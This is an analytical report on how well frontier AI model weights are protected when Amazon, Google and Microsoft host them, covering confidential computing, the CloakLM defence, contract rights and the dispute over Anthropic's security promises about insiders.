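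The 2026 attack on AMD's chips needs no device, so guards and cameras would not stop it. The attacker would presumably need deep control of the server, but confidential computing is supposed to protect the weights even from someone with that control. AMD's EPYC Milan generation dates from 2021, so a developer can reduce the risk by refusing to release keys to those chips. A further problem, which the paper's title refers to, is that a machine can prove it has the latest updates and still be insecure. The weakness behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail lies in how processors encrypt memory, so fixing it also requires new hardware, according to *TEE Anchor*.

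Security experts do not seem to consider this problem solved. In the ranking by importance that Gekker and colleagues reported, wider use of confidential computing for weights and other key parts of AI systems came fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which would protect against physical attacks more directly, came eighth.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM*, released in June 2026, is designed to make stolen memory harder to use. Serving software normally places a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong to which layer. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters small pieces of them around the accelerator's memory. It also fills the link between the main processor and the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

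Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. In another test, they used software to simulate an attacker tapping the link to the accelerator. With CloakLM, the accuracy of the attacker's copy of a small image model fell from about 90% to about 50%, the same as guessing between its two possible answers. That model was tiny compared with Claude.

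Once a model was running, CloakLM added no measurable delay to its answers. Scattering the weights took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and operators can repeat it every thousand or so calculation steps with little effect on speed. The extra traffic slows loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 18 extra minutes to load, or less if its machines load their parts at the same time. The same traffic also slows theft, but copying 48 gigabytes still took only just over eight minutes, up from 45 seconds.

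CloakLM offers very little protection against the cloud company's own administrators. It assumes that the server's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can look up where each piece of the model is. Amazon controls both on Bedrock. When Anthropic runs Claude in Azure, it manages its own software, but Microsoft probably controls the hypervisor. CloakLM could still slow down a technician who taps a cable, or another customer who finds a way to copy the accelerator's memory.

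The tests also used existing attacks, and a thief who knew about CloakLM might do better. Brown and colleagues, for example, could partly undo the rearrangement they tested. CloakLM acknowledges this risk and aims only to make theft harder. It seems worth adding to other defences because its overhead is low.

### What the marketplaces use today

Of the three marketplaces, Bedrock has the clearest public claim to confidential computing. Mantle's use of attestation fits a broad definition of the term, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic count Nitro among confidential computing technologies. But AWS has not shown that Bedrock keeps the weights from Amazon itself, a stronger protection that a developer gets by holding its own key.

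Microsoft and Google both rent out confidential machines, and OPAQUE's trial shows that an outside company can use them to control the release of a key. This does not mean that Foundry or Vertex AI runs frontier models on such machines, because a cloud company can sell confidential computing to a bank while serving GPT-6 Astra or Gemini on ordinary servers. Anthropic's guide does not show whether Claude runs on confidential machines either, because it describes how to design such a system rather than how Anthropic's partners serve its models.

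The choice also depends on who operates the service. Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so it could in principle ask for confidential machines and release the key from its own key service. On Bedrock, Anthropic would need Amazon to accept a serving program that both companies had inspected and a key service that Amazon did not control. Amazon might not want to depend on Anthropic's key service every time it starts a new group of chips, because a fault in that service could stop Bedrock from adding capacity when demand jumps.

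## What do the contracts let cloud companies do with partner models?

Amazon's contract with Anthropic determines whether Amazon would have to accept a key service it doesn't control. The two companies have published a lot about the money in their partnership but almost nothing about the weights. Microsoft and OpenAI have disclosed more.

### Five rights to a model

A cloud company with "access" to a partner's model may have any of five rights, and each has different consequences for security.

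The weakest right a contract can give a cloud company is the right to resell access to a model. The cloud company takes orders and bills customers, as with Claude Platform on AWS. It doesn't need the weights because the developer runs the model.

A cloud company with the right to host a copy of a model runs it on its own machines, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. Staff don't need to read the weights for the machines to use them, so a contract can allow hosting and forbid anyone to open the weight file. Designs such as Mantle or confidential computing can help enforce that ban.

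If the contract also lets the company's engineers inspect the weights, perhaps to study the model's structure or make it run faster, these barriers no longer apply to them. The developer would have to let them decrypt the file, and a log entry of someone opening it would no longer be a clear warning sign.

If a contract lets a cloud company adapt a model, the company can train it further, which changes its weights. The contract might also permit distillation, which means training separate models on the original's answers. An adapted version usually keeps most of the original's abilities, so its weights are also worth stealing.

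Finally, a cloud company may have the right to keep using the model after the partnership ends. The developer then cannot demand that the company delete the weights. The security of the weights depends on a company that may have become a rival and has less reason to report a break-in.

A company that uses these rights as agreed is not stealing. RAND's security levels concern people who take weights without permission, so a copy that OpenAI licenses to Microsoft is not a failure of OpenAI's security. Counting that copy as a theft in the two-target model would put q, the chance of theft from the fleet, at 100% and make every defence of the training cluster look useless. The lawful copy still raises q somewhat, because outsiders can try to steal it and employees can exceed their permission. Anyone worried about how many companies can run a powerful model without its developer's safeguards would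 want to count lawful copies as well as stolen ones.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has the best-documented rights of the three cloud companies. In January, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", in products such as its Copilot assistant. The two companies signed a new agreement that October and amended it on 27 April 2026. Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence.

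| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | OpenAI's API only on Azure | Exclusive rights, and API only on Azure, until AGI | None; OpenAI can sell on any cloud |
| Rights to research | Not described separately | Until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

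The October terms announced by Microsoft (2025) separate research from OpenAI's other technology. Research covers the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models and systems, as well as models intended only for internal use or research. For other models, it excludes the weights, the architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning (adapting) them. Microsoft also keeps its rights to these, presumably through 2032.

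The announcement is strong evidence that Microsoft has a legal right to use OpenAI's weights, but it doesn't specify when OpenAI has to deliver a model's weights or which Microsoft employees may open them. Some inspection seems likely, because rights to a model's architecture and fine-tuning code would be of limited use if nobody at Microsoft could look at either.

Microsoft can apparently also use OpenAI's technology to develop its own models. The October agreement lets it pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before OpenAI declares AGI, the agreement limits the computing used to develop the resulting models. These limits were significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time, so they constrained Microsoft little in 2025.

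The term on internal models matters most for securing a training cluster. Normally no fleet has a copy of an unreleased model, but under the October terms Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's internal models until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030. The terms don't show whether OpenAI delivers the weights. If it does, a thief could try to steal them from Microsoft months before customers can use the model, or even if OpenAI never releases it.

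The April amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI's products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft (2026) summarised the amendment in a few lines that mention neither research nor internal models. A summary that short could easily omit terms still in force, so Microsoft may well have kept its research rights.

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported on 28 July that the companies had revised the partnership "again" and that Microsoft had given up exclusive access. This is probably a late account of the April change, which it matches, but there may have been another amendment.

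None of these announcements states what Microsoft must do with its copies when the licence ends. A licence "through 2032" might require Microsoft to delete them in January 2033, or let it keep models it has already built into its products.

### How OpenAI's models reached Amazon

Amazon began reselling an OpenAI product in February 2026, when it became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

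In a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of the deal, Microsoft said Frontier would stay on Azure. "Stateless" calls to OpenAI's models, in which the service handles each request without remembering earlier ones, would also run on Azure, even if they came through Amazon. Amazon could therefore sell access to some OpenAI technology that ran in Microsoft's data centres.

The April amendment removed this restriction, so Amazon could run the models itself on Bedrock. The old exclusivity clause had limited how many companies operated OpenAI's models for customers, and therefore how many places the models could be stolen from. This protection was probably a side effect of a commercial term, and it was never complete. Directions on Microsoft notes that OpenAI had agreed in summer 2025 to run its services partly on Google's cloud, and the Trainium capacity could also have brought weights into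 Amazon's buildings.

The announced terms cover distribution, chips and investment. They don't show whether Amazon may inspect OpenAI's weights, use them to train its own models or keep them if the partnership ends.

### Anthropic's agreements with three clouds

When Anthropic made its first agreement of this kind with Amazon in 2023, the companies announced that Anthropic would train and deploy future models on Amazon's chips, and that AWS customers would get early access to tools for fine-tuning Claude on Bedrock. Fine-tuning creates adapted versions of Claude on Amazon's machines at a customer's request. It doesn't imply that Amazon may use Claude's weights to develop its own Nova models.

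Anthropic has since made similar deals with Google and Microsoft. The main source for their terms is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

| Cloud company | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending | Where customers can buy Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion so far, and up to $15 billion more | $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS |
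| Google | About $10 billion under a March 2026 agreement, and up to $20 billion more | $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Vertex AI |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, promised in November 2025 | $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Microsoft Foundry |

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports the spending figures from an amended version of the prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, gives the end dates and the terms of Google's and Amazon's further funding. Amazon provides its remaining money in steps of $5 billion as Amazon and Anthropic meet targets for computing capacity. Google's remaining funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Microsoft's promise alongside Anthropic's earlier commitment to buy $30 billion of Azure computing.

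Anthropic owes the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner, it can end each of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that never arrives. If a break-in elsewhere in one of the cloud companies made Anthropic lose confidence in that cloud's security, it would have to keep paying unless the break-in counted as a serious breach of contract. Anthropic might be able to move Claude out of the marketplace and use the machines for less sensitive work, but the public terms don't settle this.

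Investment gives the cloud companies little formal control. Amazon and Google bought non-voting shares in Anthropic, and their agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly "strategic business partners". Even a large voting shareholder would need another contract to have the right to open the company's most secret files.

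That contract does not seem to be public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviews the 33 documents attached to Anthropic's original prospectus. Rijo lists financing agreements with AWS and Google, a chip lease and two office leases, but no contract for hosting or reselling Claude. Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, including chip prices and the capacity targets behind Amazon's funding.

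| Right | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | Amazon, for OpenAI's models | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resell access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host a copy | Yes | Yes, since April 2026 | Amazon does, and Google apparently does; Microsoft supplies machines that Anthropic operates |
| Inspect the weights | Likely, but no published rules | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Adapt the model or train on it | Apparently, within computing limits | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, apart from fine-tuning for Bedrock customers |
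| Keep using it after the partnership ends | Licence through 2032; later use undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The undisclosed contract terms could forbid inspection as easily as allow it. Anthropic has good reason to forbid it, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop competing models, and may well have done so.

### What competition authorities found

Regulators can demand contracts that aren't public. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

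The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant rights to equity and revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get. "Technical information" would cover a model's weights as well as details of how it runs. The warning is therefore a reason to ask who can inspect the weights, but it isn't evidence that any cloud company has misused them.

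The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered the narrower question of whether the partnerships counted as mergers. In 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small in the UK to qualify for a review. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. These decisions have little bearing on the weights, because a company can hold a copy of a model without any influence over its developer. The decisions also predate OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock and Anthropic's 2026 agreements.

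### Reasons to misuse a partner's weights, and reasons not to

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have their own models to improve. The most recent change was at Microsoft, which introduced its own frontier models in June after its revised agreement left it free to compete with OpenAI (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). A team whose model lags behind a partner's could learn from the partner's weights, or train a cheaper model on the partner model's answers. Google would gain less from copying Claude if Gemini is already about as good.

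Amazon, Microsoft and Google already buy Anthropic's models for their own work or products, so none of them needs to steal Claude to use it. Microsoft also has its licence for OpenAI's models. Theft would mainly help a company do things a customer cannot, such as study the weights or build a rival model from them.

A cloud company can also exploit its position without touching the weights. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting, Anthropic warned of possible conflicts of interest in a confidential draft of its prospectus. Cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing they give it or how hard they promote Claude. Such behaviour would be much harder to prove than the theft of a file, and some of it might be legal.

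The cloud companies, however, have a great deal of money at stake in their partners' success. In October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, still at 20% but now with an overall cap (Quartz, 2026). Fortune (2026) expected Amazon and Google to be among the biggest winners when Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, sold shares to the public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) notes that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock.

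Reuters estimates that in 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar customers spent on Claude through their clouds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts cloud marketplaces at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total revenue in that period was $16.3 billion, so at the 2025 rate the cloud companies would have kept about $1.3 billion.

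A cloud company that secretly copied Claude could lose much of this. Copying the weights for its own use would presumably be a serious breach of contract, possibly one it couldn't remedy, so Anthropic might be able to stop making its minimum payments, which total $110 billion in Amazon's case. Anthropic could also sue, and stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States. The cloud company could also lose the trust of customers who have nothing to do with AI. A bank that keeps its records on AWS, for example, needs to believe that Amazon won't look at what companies store there.

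These penalties deter theft only if someone is likely to discover it. On Bedrock, Anthropic would probably depend on Amazon's records or an employee speaking up to learn of a theft. A developer could ask for independent inspections or its own key management service, but it has less bargaining power when marketplaces bring in nearly half its revenue. OpenAI has a similar problem and warned investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership, according to Zawya.

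The case for trusting the cloud companies' top management is therefore fairly strong, at least while a partner's success is worth more to the companies than a copy of its model. The case for trusting individual employees is weaker, because an engineer who takes a bribe to copy Claude doesn't personally lose a $110 billion contract and may not know its terms.

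## Does selling through clouds fit the developers' own security promises?

The hosting contracts are mostly secret, but AI developers have published promises about how well they will protect their weights. In November 2025, a public argument began over whether Anthropic could keep its promises while Claude ran in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What Anthropic promised

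The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. (ASL is Anthropic's scale, separate from RAND's.) Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

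For security, ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic specified which attackers it meant.

| Attacker | Did the ASL-3 promise cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
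| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |

Before 14 May, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the wider exclusion as a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that a weapons catastrophe becomes much more likely when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards, seemed more likely than theft to give that many people access. Anthropic therefore concluded that the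 "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model added little risk.

This reasoning works for an insider who keeps the stolen model or sells it to one buyer, but less well for one who publishes the weights.

Anthropic's security standard also covered copies of Claude in other companies' data centres. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

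### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude in many cloud regions, so its weights must be in many of these companies' ordinary data centres, which lack the precautions of the high-security ones built for governments.
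3. Anthropic probably has no cameras there, and no access logs that the cloud company couldn't alter. An executive who wanted Claude could therefore send a team to the machines and hide the visit, for example by editing the logs or redirecting a new copy of the model to another machine.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected from these teams, and is probably violating its own policy.

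Habryka also considered whether the cloud companies might be among the ten or so powerful groups that Anthropic had excluded. He thought this very unlikely, because their teams would have no state backing and would not need an unknown software flaw to open a server in their own building. Including Amazon and Google would also make it hard to keep the number of excluded groups to about ten.

A list of regions doesn't show where the weights are, but the argument needs only one suitable data centre at each company.

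Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The 6% does not account for the possibility that an attempt would fail.

In a discussion on Twitter, Habryka described how theft could make business sense. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Claude's weights raised Microsoft's chance of having the best model by ten percentage points. The theft would be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable on average as long as getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value.

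Max Hodak disagreed, saying that Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain and that executives would go to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with much less to gain. Volkswagen does show that large companies sometimes commit obvious fraud. But the calculation is about the company's gains and losses, while the executive giving the order would personally risk prison.

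In a postscript, Habryka raised a wider worry about Microsoft, which had just announced that it would offer Claude. He understood its data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers less capable than a state could now get the weights, though he said he was "really not confident" of this. Anthropic itself operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but Microsoft's technicians can still reach the servers.

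### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions, and that he would have agreed it was in violation if it had. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three cloud companies could extract the weights, even with its top executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered very briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. The two replies are consistent only if Anthropic applied the same standard everywhere and that standard did not cover a cloud company acting against Anthropic.

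Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more directly that the threat was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. At Claude's level of ability, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would be enough for that.

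Habryka replied that Anthropic had not limited its promise to attackers who were likely to try. He argued that promising protection from corporate espionage teams made little sense if it left out the three companies with some of the strongest motives to steal Claude. He thought Anthropic could reasonably decide not to defend against major American competitors, as long as the policy made that clear.

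Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which have no administrator login, and argued that being near a machine is different from having access to its data. This argument works well against the suggestion that an executive could simply log in, but less well against the fourth step, because NCC Group's review of Nitro excluded physical security. A different commenter thought Habryka had not shown why the cloud companies' other precautions were inadequate, and noted that the same companies run clouds for top-secret American government data. Habryka replied that Claude runs in their ordinary data centres, and offered a two-to-one bet on whether an independent expert would think Anthropic was robust to this kind of theft.

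### Who counts as an insider?

Much of the argument was about the word "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees and at most its contractors. Karnofsky also included people with authorised access at partner companies, because they are hard to defend against for the same reasons. He found support in a definition by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. He also searched RAND's study. One passage gave company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests that other people can be insiders too, but almost everywhere else RAND mentioned only employees.

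The two readings exclude very different numbers of people from the promise. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under the broad reading, while he and others he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. He expected the people covered at Anthropic to outnumber those outside it.

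Habryka then pointed out that Anthropic's footnote defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". A data centre manager could have that access without being authorised to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote was worded differently.

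If only people with authorised access are sophisticated insiders, then Anthropic's promise still includes protecting the weights from a technician who can touch the servers but isn't authorised to open the weights. Karnofsky accepted this. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said the decision was not his and he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security. Habryka still thought this level of protection unlikely but did not know how to take the question further, and the exchange ended there.

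It remained unclear whether a cloud company's chief executive would count as having authorised access. Habryka suspected that the broad reading made such executives sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky noted that excluding an attacker from the standard did not mean Anthropic would overlook a theft by that attacker.

A wide definition of sophisticated insiders could also weaken the promise against outsiders. Another commenter observed that criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If Anthropic does not promise to defend against thousands of people who have access, it is harder to believe that it is highly protected from an outsider who steals one of their accounts.

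### What depends on wording, and what on facts

| Step in the argument | What it depends on | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The promise covers espionage teams at cloud companies | Wording | Yes, the text is public |
| Ordinary cloud data centres hold Claude's weights | Fact | Mostly, since Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock |
| An executive could get a team to the machines unnoticed | Fact | No, the logs, alarms and contracts are secret |
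| The team could extract the weights | Fact | Partly; researchers have broken some protected hardware, but which protections Claude's machines use is not public |

Habryka's reading fits the wording better. In version 2.2, the footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the explanation of the May change refers to a small number of employees. Anthropic also dealt with partners' environments in a separate clause, which would be odd if partners' staff already counted as insiders. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him, but there was no such judge. Anthropic's chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy would decide what any unintentionally ambiguous wording meant, and Anthropic would aim to clarify it in the next update.

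A better reading of the text does not prove a violation. The physical attacks published in 2025 make the fourth step plausible, particularly for a company that can take its own servers apart. There is much less public evidence for the third step. Amazon could have alarms and approval rules that even a senior executive would struggle to get around, and its contract could let Anthropic check them. Habryka's case is strong enough to justify asking for evidence, but the public facts don't justify the "probably" in his title.

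### What Anthropic asks of its hosting partners

The nine security controls that Anthropic named for its hosting partners under ASL-3 were:

- multi-factor authentication, so that a stolen password is not enough to sign in
- code review by several people
- access that depends on a person's role
- integrity checks, which can reveal tampering
- logical separation between systems
- protection against insiders
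- logs for audits
- penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in
- approval before anyone gets access to model deployments

Anthropic's planning for protection against insiders presumably covers the cloud partner's own staff. But a partner's insider programme usually guards the company against individual employees. It would be much less use against an order from the company's leadership, who control the programme.

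An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get permission from a second person, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic does not specify who the second person would be at a cloud company such as Amazon. If Anthropic had to approve every request, it would know whenever an Amazon employee got official access, but if one Amazon employee could approve another's request, Anthropic might never find out. Neither arrangement would stop someone who bypassed the official system by tampering with a machine.

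Anthropic listed attacks by outsiders on cloud providers among its supply-chain threats, and badly configured cloud resources among the ways attackers could reach its systems. Its description of physical attacks mentions break-ins at offices and pressure on employees, but not data centres. The full plan may cover data centres, since this description is only a short summary.

Anthropic announced more than 100 new controls as part of ASL-3 and said outside auditors had already reviewed an early design. Audits covering the cloud companies' machines could answer much of Habryka's question if Anthropic published the results. Without those results, a list of nine control types shows what Anthropic asked for but not how well each partner implements the controls.

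### From company promises to industry recommendations

Anthropic rewrote the policy three months after the dispute, releasing version 3.0 on 24 February. It said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version, gives the fullest account of the new approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explains that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

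| Ability that calls for stronger protection | Anthropic's own plan for security | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Probably security roughly in line with SL4 |
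| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ambitious security research, and records of all critical AI development work that AI checks for threats | Probably security roughly in line with SL4 |

SL4 is RAND's level for stopping most standard operations by a foreign intelligence agency, which the ASL-3 promise did not cover. The recommendation makes no exception for copies in a cloud. Under it, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that weight theft will not make attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and attackers could steal weights from Bedrock as well as from a training cluster. A developer that followed the recommendation would have to bring its serving fleets to roughly SL4 too, or keep the model off them.

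Anthropic does not promise to do this by itself. It commits more firmly in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety case along the lines of the recommendations. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. The first situation seems unlikely while several companies are close together at the frontier, and the second would not arise if even one competitor with such a model couldn't make a strong safety case.

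The rewrite did not settle the dispute about insiders. Habryka had suggested an explicit exception for major cloud companies, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Version 3.4 contains none of Habryka's fixes, and it no longer has the list of attackers, the footnote or the separate clause about partners' environments. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on the old ASL-3 protections. The officer responsible for the policy must still review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

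Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sets much the same limits as the old promise, so Habryka's question about cloud staff still applies.

The answer could eventually change. At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic's new recommendations would not require companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all under such a regime, a developer could meet the recommendation without defending against those companies' espionage teams. It would still have to defend the copies they host against a foreign government, including one that had recruited a cloud engineer.

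### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The difference between plans and recommendations became more important in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November it had met the threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

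In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A developer in this position would probably need security close to SL4 under Anthropic's recommendation. Anthropic's August report excluded state attackers with novel methods, so it was not claiming that level for its own systems or for Amazon's or Google's. This does not violate version 3.4 of its policy, which never committed Anthropic to reaching SL4 on its own. According to its history of the policy, Anthropic has launched the ambitious security research projects it planned, but these do not protect models already on sale.

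The older policy was stricter because it required the stronger security by default, while the new one only recommends SL4 outside the two competitor situations. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic defined that acceleration as two years of average progress in one year, observed or projected. The new definition differs enough that the old rule might not have applied on the same date. Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower the old requirement if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

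### What the other companies promise

Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security around SL2 for models with dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, uses the company's own "High" and "Critical" standards rather than a RAND level, and describes kinds of controls, such as several layers of defence and limits on access. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 lists insiders and most cybercrime groups as the attackers to defend high-risk models against. Amazon's framework from the same month describes how the company secures its own models, including with Nitro, but does not name a level.

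None of these four documents appears to have a separate rule, like the one Anthropic had in 2025, for copies that another company hosts. The omission matters little for Gemini on Vertex AI or Nova on Bedrock, because the developer also hosts the model. It matters more for OpenAI, whose models now run on Microsoft's and Amazon's machines. OpenAI could reasonably treat its security standard as covering those copies, but a customer or regulator would have to ask how it checks that the hosts meet the standard.

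Amazon's framework covers only the models Amazon develops, so it doesn't apply to Claude or GPT-6 Astra, even though they run in Amazon's data centres. The developers' policies and their contracts with Amazon have to cover those copies. If someone stole Claude from Bedrock, Anthropic might have broken a public promise about its weights even if Amazon had kept every promise in its framework.

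## Could a model be served to customers at the highest security level?

In 2024, RAND doubted that standard cloud services could reach SL4, roughly the level Anthropic now recommends for the most capable models. It thought that securing any model in commercial use to SL5 would require new hardware. Two newer designs describe how an SL5 facility could run a frontier model, but neither is intended for selling access to the public.

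### What RAND asks of models in use

Ordinary cloud marketplaces already fit badly with RAND's measures for SL3. RAND (2024) recommended that developers who store weights in a cloud use a network reserved for sensitive data, and gave AWS's GovCloud, not standard AWS, as its example. It also ruled out giving any third-party service access to the weights. Bedrock serves Claude from AWS's commercial regions, on machines that Amazon runs. RAND offered its measures as a rough guide, so Amazon could argue that Nitro and Mantle provide the same protection in another way. But a developer that claims SL3 should be able to explain how the copies of its weights on marketplaces qualify.

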